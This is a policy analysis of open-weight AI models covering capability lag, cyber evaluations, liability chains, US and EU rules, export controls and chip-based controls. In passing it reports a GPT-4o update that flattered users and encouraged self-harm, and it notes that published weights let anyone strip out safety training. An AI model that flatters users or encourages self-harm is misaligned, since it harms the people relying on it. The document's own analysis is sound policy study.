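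Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 suggests that a follower can catch up with much less compute than the leader used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, scores 148. GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than six months earlier, scores 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. The scores can't be used to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of distillation. If both estimates are right, K2.5 also falls below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, though it performs about as well as a model far above that threshold.

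### Training spread over many sites

Regulators can usually find a large training run because it needs a large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes two ways of spreading a run out. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many people or firms contribute their own chips and no central organisation is in charge.

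In both cases, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different share of the data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. This used to require very fast connections. Newer methods reduce the communication by a factor of up to 500, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough. The start-up Prime Intellect trained a model called INTELLECT-1 on different continents, with the sites synchronising their copies only once every 38 minutes.

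Distributed training mainly helps the leading developers, who can use it to grow beyond the electricity supply of a single site. A government can still send an order to a company that trains this way, but a fully decentralised network would have nobody to receive the order and could keep running if some of its machines went offline. Distributed training would also let a developer split a large run among several cloud companies, none of which would see enough of it to recognise what it was.

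By mid-2025, nobody had built a fully decentralised training network. The largest models that start-ups had trained across continents had about 10 billion parameters and performed worse than ordinary models of similar size. Spreading a training run across sites does not reduce the total compute it needs, so Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. In the near term, decentralised groups may find it easier to retrain a published model than to build one, because retraining often needs less communication between sites.

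### When the leader's advantage peaks

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a leading developer's advantage will eventually shrink even if it keeps increasing its spending, because each further increase in compute improves a model by less. They compare the leader with a "meek" developer that starts with the same $1,000 budget for training a model and never increases it.

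They measure performance by loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next word or part of a word in a text. A lower loss is better. Earlier research on language models suggests this relationship:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is training compute in FLOP. L₀ is 1.7, the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, because nobody can predict human text perfectly. A is 1,070, and the exponent α is 0.155. With this exponent, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7. Each further tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left, so the improvements get smaller.

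Three quantities grow by a constant factor each year:

- **g_h = 1.4** is the growth in the number of operations that a dollar buys.
- **g_alg = 2.8** is the growth in what each operation achieves, thanks to better algorithms.
- **g_i = 3.57** is the growth in the leader's spending. Gundlach and colleagues calculate it by dividing the fivefold yearly growth in the compute used for leading models by the 1.4 that comes from hardware.

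The meek developer benefits from the first two, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The leader benefits from all three, which makes 3.92 × 3.57 = 14.0. If both start with compute C₀, the difference between their losses after t years is:

D(t) = A × C₀^(−α) × [3.92^(−αt) − 14.0^(−αt)]

Both terms in the square brackets start at 1 and shrink towards 0. The leader's term shrinks faster at first, so the difference grows. Later the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove, while the meek developer is still improving. The difference is largest when both losses are falling at the same speed, which is when the derivative of D is zero:

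ln(3.92) × 3.92^(−αt) = ln(14.0) × 14.0^(−αt)

Since 14.0 is 3.92 × 3.57, this simplifies to 3.57^(αt) = ln(14.0) / ln(3.92). Taking logarithms again gives the time of the peak:

t = ln[ln(14.0) / ln(3.92)] / [α × ln(3.57)]

The numerator of this fraction is about 0.658 and the denominator is 0.155 × 1.27, or about 0.197, so the peak comes after about 3.3 years. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, returns to compute diminish more slowly and the peak comes after about 9 years.

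The starting budget does not affect this result, but the time is counted from when that budget was enough to train a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues put that date at 2017 for $1,000, so the leader's advantage over a $1,000 developer would have peaked around 2020. The figures below use their formula with α = 0.155.

| Years since the start | Leader's budget for one model | Difference in loss, compared with its peak |
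|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 61% |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 100% |
| 5 | $580,000 | 91% |
| 10 | $336 million | 44% |
| 15 | $195 billion | 17% |

After ten years, the leader spends 336,000 times as much as the meek developer, but its advantage is less than half of what it was at its peak. The meek developer's models are then as good as the leader's were after 5.2 years. This delay of 4.8 years grows by almost half a year every year, even as the models become more similar, because the leader's later improvements are small. The lag of open-weight models, measured in months, could therefore grow while the difference in quality shrinks, or shrink while the difference grows.

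### The governance window and its limits

Gundlach and colleagues call the period of large advantage a "governance window". During this period, rules can target a few developers, and those developers can learn to handle powerful models safely before everyone has them. They acknowledge that the same period lets a small group accumulate power. They suggest that a safe organisation could gain more time for safety research by investing heavily, but this would require knowing which organisation is safe.

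Models with a small difference in loss may also differ greatly in ability. If the steps of a 32-step cyberattack are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the attack in 72% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it in 19%. Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect when they apply their model to exam questions. The more answers in a row an AI model has to get right, the longer the leader keeps its advantage.

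Their historical data only partly support the theory. Models that are cheap to run have come much closer to the best models on a test of academic knowledge. For models with few parameters, however, the gap seems to have stayed the same or grown.

New training methods cast doubt on a more basic assumption of the formula, that every developer's models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text and so approach the same limit. Reinforcement learning can teach skills that no human text contains, and AI-generated synthetic data can also change what models learn. A richer developer could then keep finding new things to teach its models. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their conclusions hold in these cases.

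Competition may also prolong the advantage. In a contest between an attacker and a defender, each side only needs to outperform the other, so even a slight lead can keep deciding the outcome. Returns might diminish again once both sides perform almost perfectly, but computer security is far from that point. Leading developers already use reinforcement learning, so the theory is a poor basis for expecting the window to close by a particular date.

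### Measuring the open-weight lag

The lag depends on which models and abilities one compares. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, use indexes of general capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests offensive computer skills itself and reports the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a separate Epoch index of those skills.

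| Source | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3, 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
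| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

For each day of its study, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This criterion favours open-weight models, because uncertainty about the scores shortens the measured lag. If open-weight models had to score higher, the average lag for early 2026 would be six months. The choice of criterion therefore makes more difference than the apparent increase from three months to four. Epoch also warns that its method may understate the lag, since open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, possibly because their developers train more specifically for the public ones.

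Raschka's two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how much the lag depends on the date of measurement. The model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and came out 64 days later. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so a figure from release day understates the usual lag.

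AISI gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks. One of these, a 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the longer attacks, GLM-5.2 only reached the level of Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company. AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, which may have made them look slightly weaker than they are.

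The open-weight models are also cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. When a capability reaches an open-weight model, more people may be able to afford it as well as obtain it.

General scores can understate how far a model lags in a dangerous ability. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found K3 far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards blocked none of the attacks.

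All of these comparisons measure the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models match, so they don't show when anyone will release an open-weight model as capable as today's best closed model. They also use public release dates, although a developer may have used a model internally for months before releasing it. The lag would be longer if it were measured from the day a capability first existed.

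The lag may also grow soon. After the US Commerce Department restricted the renting of chips in overseas data centres, the developer of the GLM models reportedly postponed its releases. Tom's Hardware suggests that the resulting chip shortage, combined with stronger defences against distillation, could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Raschka's December figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro does not yet support this forecast.

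The short lag also depends on a few companies' willingness to give away models that were expensive to train. If Moonshot, Amazon and the others stopped publishing them, most people would have to wait for training costs to fall, which would take years for anyone with a small fraction of a leader's budget. Pluralists could then no longer rely on leads being short, and advocates of governability would gain time without any new rules.

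### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She proposes expecting the capability to spread and using this time to prepare. Pilz and colleagues similarly propose that, during what they call the "critical period", large developers test how dangerous the spread of a capability would be and share their findings with governments.

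Computer security is the clearest example. A developer discovers that its new model can find flaws that earlier models missed, and gives access to trusted defenders, who use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. By the time an open-weight model with the same ability appears, they have already repaired many of the flaws that would have been easiest to exploit. AISI describes the lag as preparation time in this sense.

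The delay before a capability spreads helps defenders only if the developer notices the capability in time. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after many people are using a model. Defenders also need access to models that will assist them. Months of warning would have done little for Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026 if the hosted models had still refused their requests. If a developer keeps a new capability to itself, months of internal use increase its advantage but give outsiders no time to prepare.

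Some defences also take longer to build than the lag lasts. If protecting hospitals against a new kind of attack takes 18 months and the lag is six months, the work has to begin a year before any model can carry out the attack, so governments would have to pay for it based on a forecast. In biology, even a longer lag might not be enough. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker model.

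Past lags are also an uncertain guide to how much time defenders have. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in offensive computer skills that AISI had seen. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its measurements whether open-weight developers would repeat those jumps.

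A yearly audit, such as the one Illinois's SB 315 requires, is too slow to manage the buffer. Suppose a dangerous capability is equally likely to appear on any day of the year and an auditor visits every twelve months. With a lag of four months, the capability has a 67% chance of reaching an open-weight model before the next audit. The chance is 42% with a lag of seven months, and still 25% with nine. These figures assume that the auditor notices the capability and reports it on the same day.

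An audit can still establish whether a developer follows its own safety procedures, which change more slowly than its models. To warn defenders in time, however, somebody has to test each model as soon as it is trained and give defenders the results within days. California comes closer to this by requiring a report on every new model, but developers can wait to report until they release the model, when their competitors can start catching up too.

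## Who answers for a model after its weights are published

A developer is its model's only operator until it publishes the weights, so an authority that finds a fault has one company to instruct. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Before the weights were released, Moonshot could correct or withdraw the model. Once other people had downloaded them, Moonshot could not correct or withdraw their copies, and whoever modified, hosted, sold or used a copy took over part of the responsibility.

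### From developer to user

Suppose a developer publishes a general-purpose model. A small software firm retrains it to answer medical questions, and a cloud company runs the retrained version on its servers. A chain of clinics offers it on its website under its own brand. A patient asks about a dose, gets a wrong answer and falls ill.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls | Main exposure under EU law |
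|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the original | Its next model, but nobody else's copy of this one | Light, unless the model carries systemic risk |
| Software firm | What it changed | Its own version, until it passes that on | Liability for defects in what it sells |
| Cloud company | Who its customer is and how much computing it uses | Whether the model runs on its servers | Light, unless it sells the model as its own |
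| Clinics | Who the patients are and what they need | What the website offers and warns about | Liability for a product that carries their name |
| Patient | The answer | Whether to follow it | None |

The software firm never saw the developer's training data, so it cannot easily tell whether its retraining caused the error or exposed an older one. The clinics may not know which model they are using. With a hosted model, one company would have trained and run the model and seen the patient's question, and could have corrected the fault for every customer at once.

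*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show what control a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A developer can publish a repaired version of an open-weight model, and careful businesses will install it, but anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it.

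Anyone who has a copy of the published weights can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into them. The developer doesn't see what people do with their copies, so it may never learn that a repair is necessary. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that existing rules are not equipped for models with these properties.

### The problem of many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it becomes hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. He rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everybody collectively, because neither takes account of what each person did. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), and added that software companies claim the rights of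 owners while disclaiming liability for what they own.

Open-weight models have both problems. In the example, the developer can blame the retraining, the software firm can blame the original model, and both can blame the clinics for using it on patients, and each may be partly right. Casper and colleagues point out that several parties in different countries often modify an open-weight model in turn, which makes it harder to establish who caused a harm. They list finding better ways to trace a model's origins as an unsolved technical problem. The licence may not help either. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which offers software "as is" and disclaims all liability. A patient who never accepted the licence isn't bound by it, but a business that did may be unable to recover its losses.

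Deliberate or reckless misuse raises a different difficulty, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem. People who cannot pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to avoid it. Suppose a hobbyist with $20,000 in savings wants to publish a modified model. Testing it first would cost $5,000 and reduce the chance of a $10 million harm from 1% to 0.1%. The test is worth $90,000 to society but only $180 to the hobbyist, because he can lose no more than his $20,000. He will skip it unless he has another reason to be careful.

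Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if the police can find them. The law therefore has more effect on businesses that have assets and an address, usually the developer, the host and the company that sells the finished product. Legislators could also require these businesses to carry insurance, so that victims could still be compensated if a small firm went bankrupt.

### European law

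The EU AI Act normally requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on their models. Article 53 exempts a provider from both duties if it publishes the weights and details of the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category that usually depends on training compute. Providers of these models must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents even if the weights are public.

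Several of these duties achieve less after the weights are published. The European Commission can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a provider that has published the weights can do little more than take down its own download page. The provider can report incidents only if it hears about them, and people who run their own copies have no duty to tell it. Most of the protection therefore has to come from what the provider does before publication.

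A company that retrains someone else's model may become a provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold for that model is about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need eight weeks to reach it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) calls the result a "regulatory blind spot", because the modifications that pose the greatest safety risks need very little compute.

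A much lower threshold would also have drawbacks. By 2025, as Gomes notes, Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and many of its users were adapting existing ones. No authority could supervise a provider for each model. A better rule might depend on what a modification does, such as whether it removes a protection, but then someone would have to test the modified models.

The patient gets more help from the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and requires its manufacturer to compensate people injured by a defect, even if nobody was careless. A business that puts its name on a product or substantially modifies it counts as a manufacturer. The patient could therefore sue the clinics without working out which company behind the website caused the error. The clinics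 could then try to recover the money from the software firm.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that had published the original model would probably owe the patient nothing. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover a company that gives weights away to attract customers for its paid service.

The directive largely solves the problem of many hands for ordinary accidents, at least where a business has sold the finished product. It helps victims of deliberate misuse much less. Someone who attacks a hospital's computers with a modified model has not sold the hospital a product, and a court may not consider the original model defective just because a criminal altered it.

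### The American exemption

The Trump administration has left open-weight models out of its vetting framework. Officials told leading developers this at a closed meeting on 4 August 2026, and the exemption includes Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same, citing three people familiar with the policy. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and the government has not published the framework.

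An Agence France-Presse article in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, suggests that the administration wants to help American companies compete with China. It quotes Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, who objects that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. A commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

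The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so testing it before publication is the last chance to prevent a danger from spreading.

The administration has a practical defence. It cannot make Moonshot submit a model, so a testing requirement would mainly burden American developers of open models, whose customers could switch to Chinese ones. Officials can also test any downloadable model without its developer's help. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Testing a model after release can warn defenders, but it comes too late to stop publication.

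A compulsory licence for publishing weights might also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under American law, and recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections in case they do.

China's government can order Chinese developers not to publish their models' weights, which Washington cannot do. Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that the Ministry of Commerce had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, which might limit the transfer of model weights abroad. If China adopted these controls, other countries would gain some protection from dangerous Chinese models, but Beijing would decide which models were too dangerous to share.

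### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Running a very large model takes substantial hardware as well as the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. If a compressed version stores each in half a byte, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes. An accelerator, the kind of chip that runs AI models, often has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 18 of them just to hold the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and accelerators usually come in servers of eight, so a real installation would probably have 24 or more.

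The same arithmetic for smaller models, with sizes chosen for illustration, gives very different results.

| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | An ordinary laptop |
| 70 billion | 35 gigabytes | One accelerator or a powerful desktop computer |
| 400 billion | 200 gigabytes | Three accelerators |
| 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | Eighteen accelerators |

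Most people who want to use K3 will therefore go through a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines for paying customers. The host is a full operator that can check who its customers are, watch for attacks, close accounts and replace a faulty version. When a developer publishes a large model's weights, these powers pass from the developer to the hosts because the model needs so much hardware to run.

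The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. The leading Chinese models can be downloaded, so this suggests that many people use downloadable models without running them themselves. But the figure excludes everyone who runs their own copy, so it doesn't measure what share of all use goes through hosts.

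Serious attackers can rent the hardware, so it is a weaker barrier than its size suggests. Eighteen accelerators cost $54 an hour at an assumed hourly price of $3 each. The public's protection comes from the attacker having to open an account, pay a bill and use somebody else's data centre. That protection is absent if the attacker is a government or a large company with its own chips, and weak if the data centre is in a country that ignores foreign requests for information.

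An 8-billion-parameter model can run on a laptop without an internet connection once someone has downloaded it, so authorities have no host to instruct. Gomes mentions free programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio, that make this easy for people without technical training. These models are much weaker than K3, but small models keep improving. According to a Stanford report he cites, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years. If that continues, control through hosts will give authorities some extra time after a capability becomes downloadable, but not permanent control over it.

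### Hosts, clouds and exports

Two kinds of company are called hosts, and they can control a model in different ways. A repository such as Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026, stores weights for others to download. It can remove a dangerous model quickly, which helps in the first hours, but it can't remove the copies people have already made. A cloud company or specialised host runs the model for customers and can intervene for as long as they depend on its service.

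American law makes little use of the second kind. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but the proposal never took effect. Lawfare mentions a move to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, but that would penalise hosts for a model's country of origin, regardless of how their customers used it. A duty to monitor for attacks would apply equally to models from any country. It would also have to cover most hosts, since a customer rejected by one can take the same weights to another.

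Export controls work better on physical goods than on weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) added a control on weights, but only for certain advanced closed-weight models. According to a commentary in Just Security, an export control on open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access, and it would do little about domestic misuse. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

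In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose rented chips as one of these chokepoints. Its new rule requires data centres abroad to identify the companies they serve, and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers (The Korea Times, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026; CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Exporters also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on.

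The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the rule's size threshold at the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, in one data centre or several linked ones. Above that, a data centre needs a licence to serve companies based in China, Russia and some 20 other countries.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 750 of them could hold 41 copies of Kimi K3. The rule therefore hardly restricts the use of published models. It is meant to restrict training, but in a little over seven months, 750 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do as much computing as Epoch AI estimates was used to train Kimi K2.5. A company that wanted to train a much larger model in that time would need a licence or several unconnected data centres.

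Enforcement is also slow. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times reports that the case was still open in November 2026, after on-site checks and a request for Nvidia's records. The United States has also relaxed some of its export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

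### Controls built into chips

Gomes proposes putting controls in the chips themselves, so that people could still publish and download weights freely. In this technique, called attestation, a protected part of the chip records facts about its work and signs the record with a secret key, so an inspector can verify that nobody has altered it. The record might show that a training run used less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the model or the data. One design, FlexHEG, combines a processor that enforces rules such as a compute limit with a tamper-resistant casing.

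Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of compute.
2. The most capable models run only on approved installations, which prevents unauthorised copies.
3. Chips report regularly to a licensing authority, and lose some of their capabilities if they miss a report.

The first rule would make large training runs easier to verify, because inspectors would no longer have to trust the developer's own figures. But it has the same weakness that Gomes identifies in European law: removing safeguards takes so little compute that a record of large training runs would miss it. A record of compute also would not show a model's purpose, so it could not distinguish a model that repairs software from one that attacks it.

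The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights. Gomes writes that the rules would not restrict how people deploy models, but people could not freely download and use a model that runs only on approved installations. For the most capable models, this rule would replace open publication with licensed copies. That might be a reasonable compromise, but it gives up much of what defenders of open models want.

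Existing hardware is another obstacle. Gomes argues that governments need only put the controls in new chips, because the share of uncontrolled computing power will shrink as old chips wear out. This is a good argument about frontier training, which needs thousands of the latest chips. It is much weaker for running published models, since eighteen old accelerators can hold K3 even if all new ones have controls. Many current secure systems also protect ordinary processors better than the accelerators that large models need.

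The risks to privacy and freedom may be harder to fix than the technical problems. A government that can switch off chips could use this power against journalists, political opponents or a favoured company's competitors. Gomes cites Jai Vipra's warning that such uses are likely because surveillance tools tend to be used for new purposes. Foreign governments would also hesitate to buy chips that another country could disable. The National Law Review recounts that at the G7 summit in June 2026, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. He was talking about hosted models, but a switch in the chips would also reach open-weight models, and users would lose the independence they downloaded them for.

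Gomes would require several parties in different countries to approve any use of the switch, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to arm them. Independent auditors could inspect a permanent record of each decision, and the powers would expire unless governments renewed them. These protections would make abuse harder, but they depend on the consent of the governments that would otherwise control the switch. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes them, so Washington could pressure very few firms without waiting for an international agreement. A government might then build the controls without ever adopting the protections.

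### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes defends these chip controls by arguing that if governments restrict open-weight models without offering a supervised substitute, people will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored tools. Authorities would then see less without making anyone much safer. He accepts that restrictions can reduce some risks, and claims only that this displacement may cancel the gain.

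The claim is plausible, but his evidence for it is weak:

- **Smuggling.** American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that people evade controls on chips. It does not show how many gave up, or what people would do if a government restricted weights.
- **Forbidden tools at work.** In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools against company rules. Those tools are mostly hosted, so their operators can see the use even if the employer cannot.
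- **Growth of open models.** The millions of models on Hugging Face and the popularity of programs for running them at home show that local use is growing. But it grew while people could download models freely, so restriction cannot have caused it.

None of this evidence compares the same users before and after a restriction. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026 offers a better test, because it had a clear beginning and end. Researchers could check whether Fable's customers moved to other American models, to hosted Chinese models or to copies they ran themselves, and whether they returned in July.

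The argument also depends on what a government restricts. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers are already out of sight, so a ban on publishing new weights cannot make them less visible and might even move some of them to hosted models. A ban on hosting is more likely to have the effect Gomes fears, because hosts can see their customers, who may then move to places where nobody can see them.

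Suppose that hosts prevent 60% (an invented figure) of the harm that attackers would otherwise do with an open-weight model, and that a government then bans hosting it. If everyone who still gets access is unsupervised, the ban increases harm once more than 40% of the attackers find another way to run an equally capable model. Nearly all of them could if the model fits on a laptop, but far fewer would manage it with a model the size of K3, unless foreign hosts continued to offer it. The comparison shows why supervising hosts is usually safer than closing them, and why the displacement argument gets stronger as capable models get smaller.

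Displacement between countries is easier to predict. A commentary in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would push users worldwide towards Chinese models. Good Chinese models are already available, and The National Law Review reports that about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen family. American authorities cannot monitor the use of a downloaded American model any better than the use of a Chinese one. But they can require an American developer to test its next model before publishing it, and they would lose that opportunity if its users switched to Chinese models.

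## How much power open-weight models redistribute

Airbnb uses versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to answer many of its customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one of its assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The assistant runs on the computers of American service providers, and Airbnb has not paid or kept a contract with any Chinese developer. Alibaba therefore lacks the power that the operator of a hosted model would have to raise Airbnb's price, close its account or switch the model off.

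Pluralists want power to move from developers to users in this way. But using a model, adapting it, training its successor, profiting from it and refusing a supplier's terms are different powers, and published weights help much more with some than with others.

### What two American companies gained

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese models. They examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three said they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones per token, the unit of text developers charge for. Airbnb also told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility",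 while open-weight ones offered "full flexibility".

Anysphere used this flexibility to retrain Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 into its own programming model, Composer 2. SpaceX bought Anysphere in August 2026 at a valuation of $60 billion, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That price reflects much more than one model, but it shows that a company can build a valuable business partly on someone else's base model.

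Airbnb gains less than one might expect from its 80,000 daily exchanges. The company told Reuters, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models". Qwen gives it a second source of models, which helps in negotiations even if most of the work stays with American developers.

### A third of the work and 4% of the money

The most quoted figures on open models come from Mozilla, which announced in July 2026 that these models account for roughly a third of real-world AI use but only 4% of the revenue. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), restated the first figure as "a third of the world's AI work" and argued that companies are fighting over the difference between use and revenue.

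The two percentages come from different periods. Shrivastava (2026), in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, explains that the one-third figure is a share of the tokens that passed through the routing service OpenRouter in late 2025. The 4% share of revenue covers May to September 2025, when open models handled about a fifth of the activity. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue, which cover the same period.

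Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that closed models handled 80% of tokens on OpenRouter over those months and took more than 95% of revenue. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that customers paid on average $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, a third of the tokens would have brought open models about 6% of the revenue, so Mozilla's mismatch makes little difference to their share of revenue.

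A second platform gives similar results. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that customers of Vercel, which hosts web applications, sent 29% of their tokens to open-weight models in June but spent less than 4% of their money on them. Anthropic handled 32% of the tokens and received 61% of the money, so its average price per token was roughly 14 times that of the open-weight models.

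| Source | Whose use | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter customers | May to September 2025 | About 20% | Under 5% |
| Shrivastava, on Mozilla's report | OpenRouter customers | Late 2025 | Nearly a third | No figure for this period |
| Constellation Research | Vercel customers | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Uren, on the House report | OpenRouter's American customers | August 2026 | 60% | No figure |

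Token counts also overstate how many people choose open models, because a programming agent can use many tokens on one task and open models do much of the agent programming work. By number of requests, closed American developers were still ahead on OpenRouter in mid-2026, with Google alone receiving 28.7%.

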